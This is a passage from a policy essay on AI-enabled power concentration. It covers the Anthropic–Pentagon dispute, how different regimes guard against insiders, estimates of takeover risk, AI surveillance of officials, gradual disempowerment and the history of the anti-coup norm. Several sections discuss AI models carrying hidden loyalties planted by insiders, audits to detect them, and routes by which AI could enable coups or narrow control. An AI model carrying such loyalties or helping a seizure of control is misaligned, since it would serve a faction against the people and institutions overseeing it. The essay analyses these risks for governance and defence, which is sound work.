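On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

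Michael's memorandum is the closest thing to an official statement of fear that someone inside a state's own supply chain could turn the state's AI against it. No comparable Chinese or Gulf document is known. But Lin doubted that the fear was genuine. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model that he then called a danger, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, so officials worried mainly about secret changes in training would have had the same reason to worry about every supplier. The memorandum may still show what officials thought would persuade others, and the argument did persuade two appeals judges.

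Neither side accused the other of planning a coup. Anthropic refused a contract term openly and had no technical means of taking command of anything. Being able to refuse also gives a company much less power than being able to give orders, because a company that can withhold a drone's software can't necessarily send the drone against a parliament. Refusal can still decide who rules, as it does when an army stays in its barracks, but only if the government has no alternative. The Department had other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, and by June it was about two-thirds of the way through moving to them from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

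Having several suppliers protects a democracy against any one company, but it also lets a president replace a company that refuses him. Yoon didn't have time to replace his colonels because 190 legislators were about to vote. A president whose ministries already ran two or three interchangeable models might only need to switch to another one.

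## What the fears have in common and where rulers exempt themselves

Party-states, monarchies and democracies all have safeguards against insiders, but in each of them somebody can end up exempt. A president who can switch AI suppliers when one refuses him has the same kind of freedom as a party leader who can dismiss any general or a king who can move any cousin out of a ministry.

| Regime | Feared insiders | Existing guards | How far the guards cover AI | Whom they don't bind |
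|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-state | Factions, generals, company founders | Party command of the army, commissars, discipline inspectors, party cells in firms | Command rules cover military AI, but company checks can miss models used only in-house | The top leader |
| Monarchy or personal rule | Relatives, commanders, contractors | Rival forces, trusted relatives, foreign guards | In the Gulf, the ruler's close relatives run the AI companies | The ruler, and any heir he favours |
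| Democracy | Presidents, officers, company executives | Elections, courts, divided command, officials who can refuse | Contracts and voluntary pledges, with courts split over a supplier's limits | On paper, nobody; in practice, a leader who can replace everyone who refuses |

All three kinds of regime reject a seizure by subordinates, such as officers or engineers, or by colleagues, relatives or companies, but they differ on whether rules bind the ruler. A Chinese general or a Saudi prince who took sole command of the state's AI against orders would break a rule that his superior could enforce. It is hard to name an enforceable rule that Xi Jinping or King Salman would break by taking sole command himself. China's legislature abolished the president's two-term limit in March 2018. Democracies do write rules for their leaders, and a South Korean court gave former president Yoon Suk Yeol a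 life sentence for breaking them.

These rules don't yet cover much of what happens inside AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties, so if directors learned that a president had asked their company for something improper, the pledge would give them nobody to report it to.

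Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, writes that Washington's strategy ties the state to a handful of private firms, while Beijing has abolished the division between public and private. In both countries, a company would probably meet fewer obstacles if it tried to help the incumbent than if it tried to replace him.

### How much of the danger comes from the top

In a November 2026 essay for the newsletter of Forethought, Davidson's institute, nonplus estimated a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

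Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8 percent, so a ban that stopped all of these leaders but nobody else would remove roughly a third of the risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company.

A ban on insider seizure would not constrain the autocracy's ruler, who is already in charge and wins by beating other countries. Such a ban also fits the partnership poorly, since a president can give a company chief lawful authority in return for technical help. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warned that AI agents could give a few firms unprecedented leverage over the state. It also expected agents to give would-be autocrats precise surveillance and help with "autocratic legalism", the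 use of legal means to dismantle limits on power.

These figures are the judgements of one author, nonplus, and have wide ranges. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates, so the model can make the judgements more consistent but adds no observations. Another forum essay, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, puts the chance that current trends lead by default to stable autocracy at more than 50 percent. That estimate is for a different outcome under different assumptions, so averaging the two numbers would be meaningless. The ranking of the routes is more trustworthy than the total, because a head of government usually already commands the police and the army.

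The historical record is less clear. Goldsmith counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, while Powell and Thyne counted 200 or more successful coups up to 2010. These counts might suggest that plotters have acted more often than incumbents, but they cover different years and use different definitions, and both leave out rulers who expand their power legally.

Emmerson Mnangagwa became Zimbabwe's president after a military coup ended Robert Mugabe's 37 years in power. *The Legal Path to Autocracy* (Pousadela, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he signed a constitutional amendment that lengthened his term from five years to seven and moved the next election from 2028 to 2030. A rule against coups would have covered the military takeover but not the amendment.

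Incumbents look more important when we count people instead of events. According to *The Global Rise of Electoral Dictatorships. Is the U.S. Next?* (Kendi, 2026), nearly 4 billion people lived in countries with fair and competitive elections in 2016, and barely more than 2 billion did in 2025. Much of that fall probably comes from India, which has 1.4 billion people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, stopped classing India as an electoral democracy during this period, a decision many Indians dispute. India had no coup in these years, and critics blame its elected government for the decline.

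Elected leaders have also adopted digital tools of control. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the world's average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as in China and Russia. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big part of the reason. Their index covers measures such as surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns, so it measures how governments treat citizens more than how leaders treat their colleagues.

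Rulers may now fear citizens more than colleagues. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright consider mass protest the most significant threat to dictatorships today. According to their figures, which Democracy Digest reproduces, the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. These figures predate the current generation of AI. If they still hold, many autocrats will think of AI first as protection against mass protest, and will see a proposal to limit it as a demand to give up that protection.

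### Watching subordinates or replacing them

Many autocrats prefer loyal subordinates to able ones and put up with a badly run state. Gunitsky and Schneier point out in their October 2026 Foreign Affairs article that a ruler who could use AI to watch or replace his subordinates might no longer have to choose between loyalty and ability.

Some officials already welcome the idea of replacing people with AI. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, who said that some of her network's anchors don't exist, so they need no salary and can't be arrested. Such anchors also can't walk into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials.

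Under either option, the ruler still needs the engineers Gunitsky and Schneier call digital praetorians. He has far fewer engineers than officials to worry about, but each engineer can do more damage. Among 10,000 officials, some are certainly disloyal, and a ruler can mostly live with that. If 20 engineers maintain the system that replaced those officials, and each has a 2 percent chance of being willing to betray him in a given year, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one is willing. Requiring three engineers to approve every change would cut the risk to below 1 percent if they decide independently, but a faction could defeat this rule by recruiting engineers as a group.

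A sensible autocrat would therefore want strict rules about who can change his AI systems. But this reasoning gives him no motive to follow those rules himself, and he would probably keep a way to override them.

The thesis also holds only as long as AI systems need human staff. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they would soon run without any, though Gunitsky doesn't expect this in the foreseeable future. If the researcher is right, the engineers will lose their leverage over the ruler and become one more group whose consent he no longer needs.

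Systems that watch subordinates for signs of disloyalty also make errors. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that better technology will never remove these errors, mainly because real threats are rare. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is right 99 percent of the time will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. People also learn which signals the police look for and avoid sending them, and officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

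Their best example is the phone-based health codes that China used during the pandemic. A red code could stop someone from travelling. In 2022, after a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. The officials were using a public health system for their own ends, and no machine error was involved. A ruler might fear that subordinates who control AI would do the same on a larger scale.

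The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* objects that some of this technology works as governments intend. In Xinjiang, China combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population on an unprecedented scale. Anastasopoulos and Lian partly agree. They say AI is good at confirming the identity of people the state already suspects, but much worse at picking unknown dissidents out of a crowd.

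A ruler has files on all his colleagues, and far more than one in 100,000 of them may be thinking about replacing him. If 15 of 300 senior officials are plotting, a system that is right 99 percent of the time finds nearly all of them and wrongly accuses about three others. One that is right 80 percent of the time finds 12 and wrongly accuses 57, which would wreck most governments. Real accuracy is probably closer to 80 percent, since a state has few past plots to learn from and generals can avoid some surveillance by leaving their phones at home. Still, this arithmetic protects members of the ruling coalition much less than it protects ordinary citizens, and they should worry more about surveillance than the literature on repression suggests.

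### Which rulers might accept limits

Worried colleagues might force limits on a ruler who doesn't want them. A politburo member doesn't have to believe in checks and balances to object to an AI system that reads his messages and reports only to the general secretary. This pressure could sway a ruler who still depends on the people around him, such as a new party leader, a king whose brothers command troops, or a prime minister whose party can replace her. It would have little effect on a ruler whose colleagues can no longer remove him. In Boix and Svolik's example, it might work on a ruler with 20 percent of the country's power but not on one with 45 percent.

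Slow military purchasing of AI worries Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, more than it reassures her. She told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches global risks and careers, that an army adopting AI slowly for years may never learn to vet it properly, and may then adopt a great deal of it very fast. Colleagues who wait for an obvious threat would have to organise during that rapid adoption, and could miss their chance.

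Officials who fear surveillance may also ask for too little, settling for an exemption for their own rank. The local officials who got rid of Zero Trust protected themselves, and there is no sign that they wanted to protect anyone else. A deal that kept AI out of the Politburo's private affairs but left the army's systems under one man would calm his colleagues for a while and leave control just as narrow.

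No ruler can ignore the threat of secret loyalties in AI systems, even if he completely dominates his colleagues. He may be in more danger than a weaker leader, because he runs more of the state through one system. This argument should be most persuasive to rulers who buy AI from companies or foreigners, and to heads of government whose staff can't check what they have bought. In their summary for AI developers, Davidson and colleagues recommend audits that examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. They also recommend security that can withstand a company's own senior executives, and AI research systems that refuse to help insert secret loyalties.

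A king or a general secretary could happily impose all of this on a company. He would object only if the safeguards also had to protect against him. An audit whose results go to him alone would help him by confirming that the army's AI obeys nobody else. So a ruler who fears secret loyalties may support a rule against seizing power without supporting one against narrow control.

Still, auditors who can detect an AI's hidden loyalty to a general should be able to detect an open loyalty to the ruler. If several people receive the findings, a ruler who asked for the audit to protect himself also gives his colleagues a way to watch him. He will probably foresee this, so the hardest bargaining would be over who reads the report.

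Incumbents also have to consider who will control the AI after they leave power. A ruler can't be sure it will be his chosen heir, because whoever holds the passwords when he dies may not hand them over. An elected leader faces the same problem at every election. Feldstein and Joshi note that in Hungary, which had become increasingly autocratic, new channels outside state-controlled media and the exposure of corruption helped voters unseat a powerful incumbent. Any tools of control he had built would have passed to the people who beat him.

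An elected leader faces a choice like that of the factions who preferred a ban when their chance of winning was below 0.4. Suppose a president values an unrestricted AI system at 10 while he controls it and at −30 once a rival does. With a 60 percent chance of winning the next election, he would expect a net loss of 6 from the system, so he would accept a limit. But if the system itself raised his chance of winning to 90 percent, he would expect a net gain of 6 and refuse. Fear of losing office is therefore most likely to persuade him to accept a limit before the system can help him stay in power.

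This argument could persuade leaders who face real elections or expect to respect a term limit, as well as elderly autocrats who have no secure heir and care about what becomes of their families. Heirs might be its strongest supporters, at least until they inherit power. The argument gives no reason for restraint to a ruler who cares only about his own lifetime. A ruler with a trusted son may conclude that he should make control as narrow as possible and pass it on intact.

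### Power that nobody seizes

Hadshar expects some of the worst outcomes to involve no coup, or at least to involve much more than a coup. She and Davidson disagree about how central power grabs are, though he also takes other causes seriously. In the future she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with help from big technology companies' biased AI systems, so the candidates are people those companies like. Almost nobody has a job, and voters support whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

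Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that people would give up votes their predecessors had fought for. Hadshar agreed that the vote would probably survive in a country like the United States, but thought it might no longer affect the decisions that matter. According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar was also concerned that checks and balances, which developed over centuries to work at human speed, may not work on vast AI workforces.

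In her account, the main cause is that people lose the ability to withhold their work. Today even the poorest citizens have labour to sell, and a general strike can bring down a government. The forum essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that when machines can replace workers, capital substitutes for labour, and far fewer people own most of the capital.

Hadshar compares the result to the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil have less reason to listen to taxpayers. By her rough figures, oil supplies around 30 percent of revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, which might be because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. In that case, other democracies could survive AI too. Or it might be because 30 percent isn't very much, and a state that drew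 nearly all its revenue from AI would end up like Equatorial Guinea. Three examples are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The world is still far from this. No country earns more than a quarter of global output, and no company earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar said that if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached when she spoke, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, with historical precedent.

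*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Hadshar and describes how people could lose influence without anyone seeking power. Companies and governments replace people with machines because the machines are more competitive, and those that refuse lose out. States and economies have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that need disappears. Eventually, even the people formally in charge may direct very little.

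A rule against insider seizure would not prevent either scenario, because no one seizes control in them. A rule against narrow control would cover Hadshar's oligarchs once they were few enough and nobody could stop them, but it might apply too late, and it would not cover a process that no one directs. Fear of coups is also a poor motive for preventing such outcomes, because coup-proofing starts with a suspect and a ruler may be pleased to see voters and workers lose their leverage.

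His colleagues have less reason to be pleased. A provincial party secretary matters to Beijing because thousands of officials work through him. If AI agents took over their work, he would lose his influence in the party even if no one had plotted against him, and he could not accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

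## What the international rule against coups shows

A president ousted by his own soldiers can often appeal to the *anti-coup norm*, the expectation that other states will condemn a government installed by a coup, suspend it from their organisations or refuse to recognise it. No international rule protects a provincial official who loses his influence to software. The anti-coup norm is the closest existing test of whether different kinds of regime can agree to reject seizures of power. Many autocracies have signed some version of it, but China and the Gulf monarchies, which guard carefully against coups at home, have often helped governments installed by coups abroad.

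### How the rule spread

In March 1907 Carlos Tobar, Ecuador's foreign minister, proposed that states refuse to recognise governments "sprung from revolution against the constitution", as quoted in *Recognition of the Government of El Salvador*. Five Central American republics adopted the idea later that year at a conference in Washington, according to *Washington Treaties of 1907 and 1923*. If a coup or revolution brought down one government, the other four would withhold recognition from its successor until freely elected representatives had restored constitutional rule. Some of the signatories were not democracies. José Santos Zelaya of Nicaragua had come to power in a revolt in 1893, and Manuel Estrada Cabrera ruled Guatemala as a dictator until 1920.

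A coup leader could get around the rule by holding an election and winning it. Costa Rica pressed for stricter criteria, and the same five states agreed to them in a new treaty, printed in La Gaceta's *Las Convenciones de Washington* (1923). They would now refuse to recognise even an elected president if he had led the coup, or had held a ministry or senior command shortly before it.

In December 1931 officers overthrew the president of El Salvador, and his vice president, General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, took over. Martínez had been minister of war until a few days earlier, so the treaty barred recognition of his government even if voters elected him. His neighbours refused to recognise him, and so did the United States, which hadn't signed the treaty but followed the same policy. But Costa Rica and El Salvador renounced the treaty, the United States recognised him in January 1934,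 and he ruled for another ten years.

The 1923 treaty also required its members to forbid presidential re-election, which makes it one of the few anti-coup agreements with a real limit on incumbents. By the end of the 1930s, the rulers of Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador had all extended their own terms, and the United States continued to deal with them.

The rule mostly disappeared during the Cold War. The superpowers were competing for allies, and whoever controlled a capital could expect recognition, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023). *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh, 2022) cites a count of condemnations by Western governments and the organisations close to them. They condemned fewer than 30 percent of coups between 1975 and 1989, whereas every coup between 2005 and 2009 was condemned by at least one of them.

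The revival began in the Americas in 1991, when the Organization of American States, to which nearly every country in the hemisphere belongs, committed itself to respond to coups. A protocol signed the next year allowed it to suspend a member whose democratically elected government had been overthrown by force, and it suspended Honduras on these grounds in 2009. The rule protects only elected governments, so it offers a dictator nothing. Few dictators were in a position to sign the protocol anyway. The organisation had shut out Cuba in 1962, and Mexico, which one party had governed since 1929, opposed the protocol.

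The African Union's rule is broader. Its founding act of 2000 rejects "unconstitutional changes of government", and a 2007 charter defines them to include coups, rebel victories, and cases where an incumbent refuses to leave after losing an election or rewrites the constitution to stay. The penalty is suspension from the union, and the charter bars the people behind a coup from standing in the election meant to restore constitutional order. The leaders who took their countries into the union included Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who had both seized power in coups, and Idriss Déby of Chad, who had seized it with a rebel army.

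### Why autocrats signed, and which ones didn't

Once a ruler is in office, a rule against coups works in his favour, however he got there. He also has a lot to lose if he is forced out. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) cites figures showing that 37 percent of leaders removed irregularly are in prison or dead within a year, against 2 percent of those who leave in the regular way. If foreign penalties cut a ruler's risk of a successful coup from 6 percent a year to 4 percent, his chance of losing power to a coup within ten years falls from 46 percent to 34. The rule has very little downside for him unless someone also enforces it against him.

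The African Union rarely punishes presidents who change the rules to stay in power. In 2020 President Alpha Condé of Guinea changed the constitution and won a third term, and the union did not suspend Guinea. When special forces overthrew him in September 2021, it suspended the country within days. The union's charter on democracy covers incumbents too, but governments don't enforce it against them. Several of the presidents who would have to punish a colleague for outstaying his term have done the same.

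China and three Gulf monarchies have supported governments that took power in coups, though Xi Jinping or a Saudi king might be expected to see the attraction of a rule against coups too. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pledged $12 billion to Egypt's new rulers in the first week after the 2013 coup, according to Singh. Chinese aid to Fiji rose from $23 million to $161 million after the army took over in 2006, and Beijing calls sanctions on military governments interference in their internal affairs.

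These rulers may trust their own guards more than foreign disapproval to protect them. Most African presidents can't safely do the same. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023) reports that 45 of the continent's 54 countries have had at least one coup attempt. The norm also began as part of a campaign to spread democracy, which party-states and absolute monarchies don't want to encourage, but a rule on AI could leave democracy out.

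A harder problem is that a coup abroad sometimes installs a friendly government. The Gulf monarchies that paid Egypt's generals preferred them to the elected Islamist president the generals had removed. So fear of coups at home has not produced much support in party-states and monarchies for a rule against coups elsewhere. This is the most discouraging fact in the norm's history for anyone who hopes a shared fear of insiders will lead to a shared rule on AI. A government might likewise welcome a friendly faction taking over a neighbour's AI systems.

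### The United Nations and the lowest common denominator

The UN Security Council at first responded boldly to coups. After soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, the Council eventually imposed sanctions, and in 1994 it authorised "all necessary means" to remove the junta. The junta gave way when an American-led invasion was imminent. In 1997 the Council demanded the return of Sierra Leone's elected president, and he was back in office the following year after West African states intervened.

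These were exceptions. In *La institucionalización de normas según el denominador común más bajo*, the Spanish version of an article on the norm's fate at the UN, Tansey (2019) counts 44 successful coups between 1991 and 2018. The Council passed a resolution or issued a formal presidential statement invoking the norm after only seven of them, about one in six. It did neither after coups in Pakistan, Thailand and Egypt, which were strong enough, or had strong enough allies, to avoid attention. It also did neither in 1995, when Qatar's crown prince deposed his father.

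The Security Council's permanent members wanted to keep deciding case by case, so UN officials who wanted more consistency worked on the rules they controlled themselves. In April 2009, UN staff had embarrassed the organisation by inviting Andry Rajoelina's government, which had recently taken power in Madagascar in a coup, to a donor conference for Somalia. The African Union, which was trying to isolate that government, complained.

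That November, officials proposed a coordinated response to every coup. They raised the possibility of withholding invitations and development aid, and of reviewing whether a coup government could still send troops on peacekeeping missions, for which the UN pays. The UN's lawyers doubted that the Secretary-General could punish member states on his own authority. The peacekeeping department opposed an automatic ban because it needed every soldier it could get. The final version, Decision 2009/24, set up a working group that could meet within 24 hours of an unconstitutional change of government, but it contained no automatic penalty.

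Tansey calls this a "lowest common denominator" approach, in which officials settle for the strongest rule they can get without member states' agreement. Those involved told him they had got what they wanted and that responses had become less improvised. They had at least stopped different parts of the UN from contradicting one another.

### Losing momentum

The norm has advanced further on paper than in practice. Tansey (2017), in *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*, describes new standards that call for restoring ousted leaders and keeping coup leaders out of future politics, and concludes that these standards did not fully meet their early promise. Authoritarian powers resist enforcement, and democracies make exceptions. Since the 1980s, American law has cut off many kinds of aid to a country if a military coup removes its "duly elected" leader, but no law requires the State Department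 to decide whether a coup has taken place. After the Egyptian coup, the department declined to make that decision, and Congress then added wording so that aid could still go to Egypt.

*Norm waverers and norm enforcement* (Plunkett and Tansey, 2024) sorts governments into promoters, who punish coups; resisters, who shelter the people responsible; and waverers, who are pulled both ways. The paper applies these categories to Myanmar, where the army overthrew an elected government on 1 February 2021. The United States, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions within a month. China and Russia kept the Security Council from acting. In June, China became the first state to recognise the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, and Russia offered his government military training and banking services.

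The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was the organization that wavered. Its ten members at the time included one-party states (Vietnam and Laos), an absolute monarchy (Brunei) and elected governments such as Indonesia's, much the same mix of regimes that a rule on AI would have to unite. After the coup in Myanmar, ASEAN took more than 80 days to hold an emergency meeting, and more than three months after that to appoint the envoy it had promised. In October 2021 it barred Myanmar's military leaders from its summits. Singh overlooks this ban when he writes that ASEAN imposed no penalties after the coup, but he is right that its members had little enthusiasm for punishing anyone.

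Several members justified the ban by pointing to ASEAN's reputation, including Thailand's prime minister, Prayuth Chan-o-cha, who had led a coup in 2014. Meanwhile, Myanmar's military government kept attending less prominent events, including meetings of economic and defence ministers and a shooting competition between armies. When ASEAN reviewed its policy in 2022, it no longer mentioned democracy or constitutional government. Plunkett and Tansey call this "false enforcement", in which governments punish an offender because other governments are watching, without much caring whether the offender changes its behaviour. This may weaken the norm.

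A more hopeful reading is that a very mixed group of regimes agreed on a penalty for coups, and didn't need to be sincere to do it. But they acted under outside pressure, much of it from the United States, which would be one of the main states that a rule on AI had to restrain. It's hard to see who could put similar pressure on the United States.

### Whether the norm prevents coups

Coup attempts averaged nine a year during the Cold War and 3.7 a year over the next three decades, according to Singh, a fall of almost 60 percent. The international rule against coups explains only part of this fall. Attempts also became rare in the Middle East and Asia, where the main regional organisations had no real anti-coup rule, and they fell by just 20 percent in Africa, which had the most elaborate one. But Africa also has many poor countries with recent histories of coups, which makes new attempts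 more likely, so it might have had even more of them without the rule.

Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) analysed 65 years of African data in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* and found a meaningful decline in coup activity, more pronounced than the effect of the end of the Cold War. They also found that the African Union deters coups just as well in countries where it ought to have little leverage. This slightly strange result could mean that disapproval matters more than punishment, or that something else was reducing coups at the same time. In other statistical work cited by Singh, criticism has more effect when it comes from a major power, a trading partner or an ally, which fits the usual idea of deterrence better.

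Singh's interviews give another reason for caution. West African officers who had plotted coups told him that they knew about coups in other countries but didn't consider them relevant, because they were focused on conditions at home, above all in the army. Such plotters may also pay little attention to whether coups abroad are punished.

The norm has clearly changed what coup leaders say. Since the Cold War, successful ones have been three times as likely to deny that they carried out a coup and 45 percent more likely to promise to hold power only temporarily. Coup leaders who lie about breaking the norm think that somebody important believes in it, but that is a much weaker effect than deterrence.

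### The coups since 2020

In September 2017, *Silent Guns* (Schiel and Powell 2017) noted that Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt. Four years later, ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, counted more successful coups in Africa than in any year since 1999. Regional bodies responded to most of the main African coups between 2020 and 2025, but the coup leaders usually stayed in power.

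| Coup | Who lost power | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Elected president | Suspension, closed borders | Sanctions ended in October, after the junta named a nominally civilian government |
| Chad, April 2021 | The legal successor to a president killed in battle | None | The late president's son took over and won an election in 2024 |
| Mali, May 2021 | Interim president | Suspension, later a trade and financial embargo | Embargo ended in July 2022 |
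| Guinea, September 2021 | President in a disputed third term | Suspension, sanctions on the junta | Coup leader won an election in 2025 |
| Sudan, October 2021 | Transitional government | Suspension | War between rival generals from April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso, January and September 2022 | Elected president, then the officer who had replaced him | Suspension | Army still in power when the country left the regional bloc in 2025 |
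| Niger, July 2023 | Elected president | Suspension, embargo, threat of invasion | Most sanctions ended in February 2024 |
| Gabon, August 2023 | President whose family had ruled since 1967 | Suspension | Coup leader won an election in 2025, and the African Union readmitted Gabon |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Elected president | Suspension | A colonel became president |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Elected president | Suspension | A general became interim president |

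Chad escaped suspension largely because its army was fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram, and neighbours that relied on it argued for leniency. Gabon's readmission is harder to justify legally, because the African charter bars coup leaders from standing in the election that follows. The 1923 treaty had the same bar, and in both cases other governments relented once the coup leader was securely in office. Rajoelina, the president who fell in Madagascar, had himself led the coup government that caused the UN so much trouble in 2009.

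The strongest sanctions produced some of the worst results. After Mali's second coup, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) froze the government's assets and banned most trade with it. The junta persuaded Guinea, which was also under military rule, and Mauritania, which isn't an ECOWAS member, to ignore the embargo. It blamed ECOWAS and France for Malians' hardship, and many Malians believed it. The embargo also hurt Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, where meat became more expensive. ECOWAS lifted the embargo without getting the concessions it wanted. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger later formed their own alliance, and in January 2025 they left ECOWAS.

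ECOWAS did better in Benin on 7 December 2025, when soldiers announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Nigerian aircraft struck the mutineers, ECOWAS ordered in troops, and the attempt collapsed within a day. It's much easier to help a president who is still in his capital than to return one to power. But the Nigerians knew within hours that a coup was under way because the plotters had announced it.

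### Whether the rule shields dictators

A rule that protects whoever is in office will protect some terrible governments. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years, and the country became a democracy. Under a rule like the African Union's, Portugal's neighbours would have had to suspend it from their regional organisation because of the coup.

Researchers disagree about how typical Portugal is. Several studies that Dahl and Gleditsch review find that coups make a transition to democracy more likely, partly because new rulers need foreign aid and some claim to legitimacy. Others find that a coup against an autocrat usually brings in another autocrat and more repression.

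Dahl and Gleditsch think both sides are partly right. They built a global dataset with the exact dates of coups, mass movements and changes in political institutions, so that they could tell which came first. They found that after a coup, a country is more likely to become more democratic and also more likely to become less so. Mass movements favour democratic change, and a coup almost doubles this effect. Without a mass movement, a successful coup tends to make the country more autocratic. But mass movements may form where a regime is already failing, in which case the change attributed to the coup would have happened anyway.

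Only 13 percent of coups happen in the same calendar year as a mass movement, and about 40 percent within four years of one, so the promising kind are a minority. The plotters' own explanations don't help much in identifying them. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who convincingly told him they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He then discovered that they had started considering a coup years earlier, when the situation was very different.

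An insider seizure of AI would probably happen out of public view, without crowds in the streets. It would most resemble a coup "from above", the term *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) uses when leading officers fight other members of an authoritarian elite for power. If the evidence on ordinary coups applies here, seizures without popular support are the least likely to end in democracy, so a ban on them would prevent fewer transitions to democracy than a ban on all coups.

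However, a ban on all interference with a government's AI could be worse than the coup rule, because it would protect a dictator's surveillance system from an engineer who disabled it to let protesters gather. The Organization of American States avoids this problem by protecting only elected governments, but no party-state or absolute monarchy would sign a rule on AI with that condition.

### What a rule on AI could borrow

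The African Union got autocrats to sign its rule against coups by forbidding certain ways of taking power without requiring members to be democracies first. A rule on AI could attract them in the same way, by forbidding anyone to take control of a state's AI systems in secret or against that state's own procedures. It could also copy the UN's modest working group. Governments that would never agree on penalties might still agree to consult within 24 hours of a suspected seizure, which would make them less likely to accidentally help the people responsible.

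Other parts of the coup rule would be much harder to transfer. Coup plotters act in the open, yet observers often disagree about whether an event was a coup. Schiel and Powell counted no attempts in Africa in 2016, but *African coups in the COVID-19 era* lists 2007 and 2018 as the first years without one in over half a century, so it must count at least one in 2016. When officers took over Guinea-Bissau in 2025, the former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who was there to observe the election, called it a "ceremonial coup" and suggested that the ousted president was involved. If people in the country can't agree whether a public announcement by soldiers is a coup, foreign governments will struggle to recognise a hidden change in who controls a model.

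Outsiders also have the most influence over countries that need their money. The eight countries with coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 were all in the poorest fifth of the world's economies, and the penalties often failed even there. The states with the most capable AI, by contrast, are rich and well armed. The two furthest ahead, the United States and China, can each veto any UN Security Council resolution against them.

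The rule against coups also applies only once a coup has happened, which is tolerable because juntas tend to be fragile. Fewer than half of coup leaders are still in power two years later, according to Dahl and Gleditsch, so other governments can sometimes wait for the next change of leader. They could wait much longer if AI let a leader govern without the colleagues who might otherwise have removed him.

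## What the custody of nuclear weapons shows

Other governments can often wait for a junta to fall, but waiting is much more dangerous if the junta might control nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have therefore given rival states a reason to worry about each other's insiders, which ordinary coups seldom do. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of case studies, counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons. Four of them, France, China, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, went through political crises that affected who controlled the weapons. There is no evidence that anyone stole a working bomb in these crises, but in some of them the state came close to losing control of its weapons.

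### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls these requirements "always" and "never", and they conflict. A state that wants to be sure of striking back after a surprise attack spreads its weapons out, moves them around and lets commanders fire if they lose touch with the capital. But it gathers the weapons in a few places and keeps the codes at the centre if it wants to be sure that nobody fires without orders. Feaver calls central control *assertive*, and control left to commanders *delegative*.

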